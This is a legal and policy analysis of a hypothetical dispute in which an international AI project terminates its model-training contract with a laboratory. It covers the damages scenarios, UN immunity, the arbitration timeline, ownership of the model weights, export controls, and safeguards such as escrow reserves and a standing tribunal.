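| What the arbitrators decide | Invoices | Wind-down costs | Lost fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory broke the contract | $120m | None | None | $120m, less any damages it owes |
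| The project could leave without a reason | $120m | $90m | None | $210m |
| The project had no right to leave early | $120m | $90m | $560m | $770m |

Whether the amount is $210 million or $770 million depends first on the clause that lets the project terminate the contract on sixty days' notice. Under the United Nations conditions, the main contract can override this right, but an end date alone probably doesn't do so. The laboratory would need an explicit promise that the project will not terminate without cause.

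Even with that promise, the laboratory might not recover its $560 million, because arbitrators might apply the UN's payment limit to a wrongful termination too. Equipe '90 recovered lost profit, but its contract had no termination clause. The laboratory should therefore negotiate an exception to the payment limit and restrict the project's separate right to end the contract after a funding cut.

The $560 million is probably a maximum. The laboratory would have earned the fee gradually until the end of 2034, so at a discount rate of 5 per cent the fee was worth about $515 million when the contract ended. Arbitrators would probably also deduct whatever the laboratory earned by using the same staff and chips for other customers. If the laboratory replaced half the fee this way, its loss before discounting would be $280 million.

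### The first day

On 1 May the laboratory must start closing down the work and handing over what it has produced. Under the UN's terms, the project owns the intellectual property the laboratory developed for it, which should include a model trained from scratch under the contract.

Ownership is less clear if the laboratory further trained a model it already owned. The laboratory keeps its rights in the earlier model, and the project gets only a licence to use that model for the contract's purposes. The later training is useless without the earlier model, so both sides would have a reasonable claim to the same file.

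Even if the project clearly owns the weights, the laboratory holds them on its servers. The UN's immunity treaty, which Reinisch quotes, protects the organization's property "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The same wording would let the project stop the laboratory's bank from seizing the weights to cover the laboratory's debts, and stop the laboratory from asking a court to sell them to pay the laboratory's invoices. But immunity only blocks legal action against the project and its property, so it does not help if the laboratory simply keeps its servers locked.

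The laboratory could try to justify keeping the weights by arguing that the project has not paid $120 million. The UNIDROIT Principles generally let a party withhold performance until the other side has done what it had to do first. The project could answer that the contract forbids liens and requires a handover as soon as the laboratory receives notice. The project's argument fits the text better, though the laboratory's would be reasonable if the invoices had been overdue for months. Even if it won on this point, the laboratory could not delete the weights, because the contract requires it to preserve property in which the project has an interest.

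The contract gives the project a limited right to enter the site. The UN's conditions allow investigations for three years after termination, with access to the contractor's premises, staff and documents at reasonable times. Investigators could check the access records to see whether anyone had copied the weights, but they could not take the weights away.

The project would be in a much better position if its headquarters agreement had made the data centre part of its premises. National authorities could not enter without the project's consent, and its own guards could control the building. The laboratory would then be locked out, with no court to help it recover its chips.

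### The first month

In May neither side can get an order from arbitrators because none have been appointed yet. Suppose the laboratory asks for a settlement on the day it receives the notice, and the contract names an appointing authority. Under the UNCITRAL (2010) rules, the full tribunal might not be in place until late October.

| Date in 2031 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The project gives notice, and the laboratory asks for a settlement |
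| 1 July | The laboratory begins arbitration and names an arbitrator |
| 31 July | The project's time to name an arbitrator runs out |
| 30 August | The authority should have named one for the project |
| 29 September | The two arbitrators should have chosen a third |
| 29 October | If they have not, the authority should have done so |

Until then, only a national court can make an urgent order. The project can ask for one in the laboratory's home country, but the laboratory cannot get one against the project unless the project waives its immunity.

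The project does not have to sue if the laboratory cooperates. If the laboratory refuses, the project will eventually need a court, since arbitrators cannot send anyone to open a server. Immunity does not prevent the project from suing, although Reinisch thinks organizations are generally reluctant to litigate.

The project might ask the judge for three different orders:

- **Preserve the weights and stop using them.** This is the easiest order to get, because it costs the laboratory relatively little if it has no other use for the model.
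- **Give the project a copy.** This is harder, because the project would receive much of what it hopes to win in the arbitration before anyone had decided who owned the weights.
- **Delete the laboratory's own copies.** A judge would be reluctant to order this early, because nobody could undo it. Giving a sealed copy to a neutral custodian would be safer.

### Whether suing exposes the project to counterclaims

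A foreign state that sues generally cannot claim immunity from a counterclaim about the same dispute. A court might apply that rule to the project, since the laboratory's $210 million claim comes from the same contract. The project could reply that its treaty requires an express waiver, and that asking for its weights back does not expressly waive immunity from a claim for money.

The arbitration clause gives the project a better answer to the counterclaim, because the laboratory agreed that arbitrators would decide what the project owes. The judge can therefore leave the counterclaim to them. To keep this argument, the project should ask the court only for temporary protection, not for a final decision on who owns the weights.

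The judge could still attach conditions, such as a deposit to cover the laboratory's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the project refused to pay, it would probably not get the order. Arbitrators have a similar power under the UNCITRAL Rules and can make the party that requested an unjustified order pay for the damage.

The project has no such protection from counterclaims in the arbitration. The Rules allow the respondent to bring one if the tribunal has jurisdiction over it. If the project starts an arbitration to recover its weights, it should therefore expect to defend against the $770 million claim in the same case.

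### What the laboratory misses without a court

A real dispute between an AI company and a government shows what the laboratory would lose. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon from labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The two sides had been negotiating a $200 million contract, and Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans.

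The judge made the order permanent in August. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic through powers outside the disputed transaction. In September, however, a different court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic under another rule, according to *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026).

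So even a customer without immunity can usually stop buying. The project's immunity hurts the laboratory mainly by leaving it without a judge who can prevent retaliation. This would matter a great deal if the project also decided who may train large models, as it would under Forethought's plan. The project could end the contract and then refuse the laboratory permission to train its next model. No national court could order the project to reconsider, and arbitrators might decide that the contract gave them no power over training permits.

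### The first year and secret evidence

By May 2032 the tribunal has existed for about six months, and the two sides are probably still exchanging written arguments. Delay hurts both sides because the weights are losing value as other developers release better models, and the laboratory has to finance its unpaid claim.

If the arbitrators award $210 million two years after the contract ended, simple interest at 4 per cent adds $16.8 million. Over those two years, the laboratory pays about $39.5 million in interest on a bank loan of the same size at 9 per cent, compounded yearly, so it loses almost $23 million by waiting.

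Ordinary business secrets should not cause much trouble, because UNCITRAL hearings are closed unless both sides agree otherwise. Government secrets are harder to handle, because the laboratory's home state might forbid it to disclose how it protected the weights, and the project's members might refuse to release the security assessment that led them to end the contract.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) shows how secrecy can block a contractor's defence. The US Navy had ended a $4.8 billion contract for a stealth aircraft because the contractors were behind schedule, and it demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The contractors said they were late because the government had not shared what it knew about stealth technology, but no court could examine that claim without exposing state secrets.

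A lower court had once awarded the contractors $1.2 billion by treating the termination as one for convenience. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both sides' claims to the money. It left the parties where they were on the day they filed suit, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*.

If arbitrators did the same in the invented case, the laboratory would keep the weights and the project would keep the $120 million. Secrecy would favour whichever side already held what the other wanted. That is a bad way to decide who controls a powerful AI model, though it might be acceptable for money that two parties have already spent.

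Arbitrators under the UNCITRAL Rules do not have to follow the American approach. Each side must prove the facts it relies on. If a side fails to produce evidence and has no good reason, the tribunal may decide on the evidence it has. A state's refusal to declassify a document may well be a good reason, but that side must still prove its facts. If the project accused the laboratory of poor security and could not show the evidence, the accusation would probably fail.

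The project can avoid that problem by using its right to leave without a reason, as it did here. It then has to pay the $90 million in wind-down costs, but it doesn't have to prove anything secret. The laboratory may struggle to prove those costs if it cannot disclose details of its chips or power contracts. A fixed schedule of termination payments would help both sides.

The tribunal could also appoint an expert with security clearance to examine the evidence and report only his or her conclusions. But under the UNCITRAL Rules, each party may examine any document the expert relied on, so the contract would have to restrict that right in advance. The laboratory should agree to this only if it has a say in choosing the expert.

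### Whether export controls could block the handover

A government may forbid a laboratory to hand over the weights even if the laboratory wants to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the company disabled both models that night.

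The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners and their foreign staff for one of the models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the government's legal theory novel and describes a customer's lawsuit against it. If a similar order applied to the invented laboratory, the laboratory might need a licence to hand a disk to the project's staff in the same building, because many of them would be foreign.

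China's draft export list of October 2026 could have a similar effect on a Chinese laboratory. It would require a licence to export core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also reports that deploying such a model overseas would count as an export. Some categories would face a complete ban, including large models trained on China's "core data" and provided as services, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

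The list was still a draft at the start of December, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) notes that the government had not yet settled its final scope. But a duty to register exports already applies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it covers transfers of ownership abroad and exports that have begun but not finished. An old contract would therefore not protect a handover still under way.

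The project might argue that its treaty exempts it from these controls. The UN is exempt from customs restrictions on "articles imported or exported for its official use", and the project could argue that model weights qualify. A government would probably reply that the exemption is for things like office equipment and vehicles, and that a file is not an article. Also, the laboratory would be the exporter, and it has no immunity and could be prosecuted. A treaty could settle the matter by requiring members to license transfers to the project.

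Without such a rule, the laboratory would face a conflict in the UN's terms, which require contractors both to obey national law and to refuse outside instructions. If the project treated a licence refusal as an outside instruction, it might call the laboratory's compliance a breach and refuse to pay the $90 million in wind-down costs. The UN's definition of force majeure would not clearly help the laboratory, because it mainly covers natural disasters, war and similar events.

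Arbitrators would probably not punish the laboratory for obeying the law, but the laboratory should not rely on that. The contract could provide that a licence refusal suspends the duty to deliver and does not count as a breach. The project should insist on a licence for the final handover before it pays for any training, while the laboratory still has a strong reason to help get it.

### The same dispute with a government laboratory

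Suppose a national ministry runs the laboratory instead. If it works at cost, there is no 8 per cent fee and so no $560 million claim. Its wind-down costs might also be lower, because it can move some staff to other work. At most $210 million is then in dispute, and the ministry has a simple way to collect it. If the state contributed $700 million a year to the project, it could withhold 30 per cent of one year's contribution, though this might break the treaty.

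The two sides would probably negotiate. Reinisch finds that organizations and their member states seem to prefer this, and that only four arbitrations between organizations and states or other public bodies were publicly known in 2016. Two concerned taxes, and the other two ended without an award. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has suitable rules, but few parties have used them.

Recovering the weights would be much harder. The project would have to ask the state's own judges to take a strategic asset away from their government. A foreign court would face the state's immunity and could not enforce an order over the servers anyway. The same government would also decide whether to grant the export licence. It could refuse and then tell the project that the law prevented delivery.

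The other members would have more influence over the state than a court would. They could suspend its vote or its access to the project's other models, if the treaty allowed it. The project therefore faces a smaller financial risk with a government laboratory, but a larger risk of never getting its model back.

### A treaty duty to arbitrate

A treaty could require the project to arbitrate every contractor's claim. This would change little in the invented case, because the contract already has an arbitration clause. The laboratory would still claim the same amount and wait almost six months for a tribunal. The requirement would be more useful to a contractor that had started work before agreeing with the project on how to settle disputes.

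A project treaty could include an offer of arbitration that only companies with a direct contract can accept. Many investment treaties contain a similar offer to investors, who can then begin a case without a separate agreement. Copying the UN treaty's promise of "appropriate modes of settlement" would not be enough because, as Reinisch explains, lawyers have not interpreted it as an offer of arbitration that a private party can accept.

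Guaranteed arbitration would also benefit the project, because it gives European judges less reason to set immunity aside. The main disadvantage is that the project could not refuse to arbitrate a weak claim, but the arbitrators could make the loser pay the costs.

A duty to arbitrate can fail if one side refuses to begin. The headquarters agreement between the UN and the United States provides for arbitration, but the two disagreed over whether the United States had to arbitrate when a US law threatened to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. In 1988 the International Court of Justice advised that it did. The arbitration never happened, because a US court held that the law did not require the closure. An AI treaty should therefore let an appointing authority form the tribunal without the project's cooperation.

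### A standing tribunal or an emergency arbitrator

A standing tribunal would already exist on 1 May, and its members would have security clearance. It could hear the project's request for the weights within days. If three part-time judges and a small office cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.15 per cent of the laboratory's annual contract.

There are precedents for a permanent body that hears such claims. The International Law Commission's drafting committee mentioned the court of the Economic Community of West African States, which lets private parties bring contractual claims. The project's tribunal could be much smaller.

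Speed alone would help the project more than the laboratory, because courts could enforce the tribunal's orders only against the laboratory. The laboratory would still gain something, because UNCITRAL's Rules allow separate awards at different times. The tribunal could quickly order payment of any invoices the project did not dispute and leave the $560 million for later.

The laboratory should worry about who appoints the judges. If the project's members choose all three, the laboratory would be in much the same position as Siedler, whose employer's member governments appointed the appeals commission. An outside authority could choose at least one judge, and the laboratory could have a right to object to any of the three.

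An emergency arbitrator would cost less than a permanent tribunal. The contract should list arbitrators who already have clearance, since vetting a new one could take longer than forming the ordinary tribunal. It should also exempt urgent requests from the sixty-day settlement period. Otherwise, if the laboratory or the project needed emergency help in May, it might have to wait until July to ask for it.

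### A limited waiver of immunity

The project could let one named court enforce urgent orders and final awards. The court could then stop the project from giving the laboratory's trade secrets to a competitor, or make it return equipment. The laboratory could also collect its $210 million from a specified bank account.

Governments would worry about a judge in one member state interfering with AI development, so the waiver could exclude the project's weights, chips and premises, as well as any order to start or stop a training run. A judge could then make the project pay a debt without directing its research. ESA's exception for arbitration awards is narrower, because its property remains immune from provisional measures.

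The laboratory might accept a lower price in return for a waiver. If it sees a 5 per cent chance that the project will end the contract and refuse to pay $210 million, it should want about $10.5 million extra for that risk, and a waiver would remove much of the reason for this surcharge. A judge who can protect both sides may also be more receptive to the project's own urgent requests.

The treaty must allow the waiver. If it used the UN's wording, the project could not validly promise in advance to let a court seize its money, so the negotiators would have to change that wording before the project signed its first large contract. Even a valid waiver is of little use if the project has no money, as the International Tin Council's creditors found.

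### Money and weights in reserve

A reserve would give the laboratory the most reliable protection. Before work begins, the project would put $210 million into an account at an independent bank. The bank would pay the laboratory when arbitrators issued an award or both sides agreed. The laboratory could collect without overcoming the project's immunity, even if the project had closed.

The amount is 2.1 per cent of the contract's total price of $10 billion, or about five and a half weeks of spending. If the money earned one percentage point less in the reserve than elsewhere, the reserve would cost $2.1 million a year. A reserve for the full $770 million claim would be much harder to justify to governments, because it would set aside almost five months of the laboratory's budget for a loss that arbitrators might never find had occurred.

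The project could not easily build up the reserve gradually. If it set aside 2.1 per cent of each payment, the account would contain only $63 million after eighteen months. To avoid the problem that Supreme had with NATO's account, the laboratory should also insist that the bank act on an award without the project's permission.

A cash reserve protects only the laboratory, so the project should ask for similar protection for its access to the weights. Every month, the laboratory could deposit an encrypted copy with an independent custodian in its own country and divide the key between two other institutions. An urgent order from the arbitrators would release the copy to the project, subject to an export licence. Together, the reserve and the deposit would stop the project from using its immunity to avoid paying and the laboratory from using its possession of the weights to demand more money.

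Both deposits would have to be in place before the dispute began, when neither side knew which of them would need the deposits more. The custodian would also have to protect an extra copy of a frontier model from theft. If the members do not trust anyone to do that, they may reasonably do without the copy and rely on a fast court order.
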